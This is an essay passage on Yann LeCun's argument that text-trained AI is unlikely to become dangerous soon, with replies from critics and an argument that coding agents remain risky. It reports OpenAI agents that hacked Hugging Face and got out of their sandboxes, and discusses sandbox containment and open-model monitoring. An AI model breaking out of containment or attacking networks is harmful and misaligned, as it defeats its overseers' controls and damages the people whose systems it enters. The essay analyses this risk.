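People who think AI could soon become dangerous usually expect it to become far more capable first. LeCun has used the limits of text to argue that AI won't become that capable soon. According to OODA Loop's summary of remarks he made while still at Meta, he called text "a very poor source of information" and said that society would probably get "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI years before human-level AI. On the podcast in 2025, he dismissed the idea of "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, a phrase associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

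LeCun made his clearest recent statement about the danger of AI on 1 October 2026. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. When she asked about the OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, he said they were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable".

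The column in Perfil replied that the same diagnosis can lead to the opposite conclusion. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blames the hack on OpenAI's management, but he concludes that companies must answer for what their systems do, while LeCun concludes there is nothing to fear. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, disagrees with LeCun about timing. He said in October that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, even though models still struggle with things people find easy.

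Part of the quarrel is about open models, which anyone can download and modify, rather than about text. In November LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments would ban open models and leave him in control. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. He has long worried that once a developer releases such a model, nobody can monitor it or take it back.

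Text-trained systems could still be harmful even if LeCun is right about text. An agent that breaks into a server has to predict how a computer will respond to a command, not how a cup will fall, and the commands, files and error messages it works with are all text. LeCun agrees that LLMs are becoming very good at writing code, which is the skill such an agent needs most.

LeCun's other criticisms of LLMs make them sound more dangerous. He told Gamble that they can't predict the consequences of their actions, and in Paris in February 2025 he complained that developers make them safe by fine-tuning instead of by design (Language Log has the transcript). Anyone who believes both has good reason to worry about giving LLMs access to a company's network. LeCun could answer that a hacked company is very far from human extinction, and that better sandboxes would contain systems like these. That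 is reasonable, but it depends on how well people build and guard the sandboxes, and the July agents got out of theirs.

The inference also relies on developers continuing to train on text alone, which the leading ones no longer do. Even if LeCun is right that a system needs video to understand the physical world well enough to be dangerous in it, several companies, including his own, are trying to build that system.
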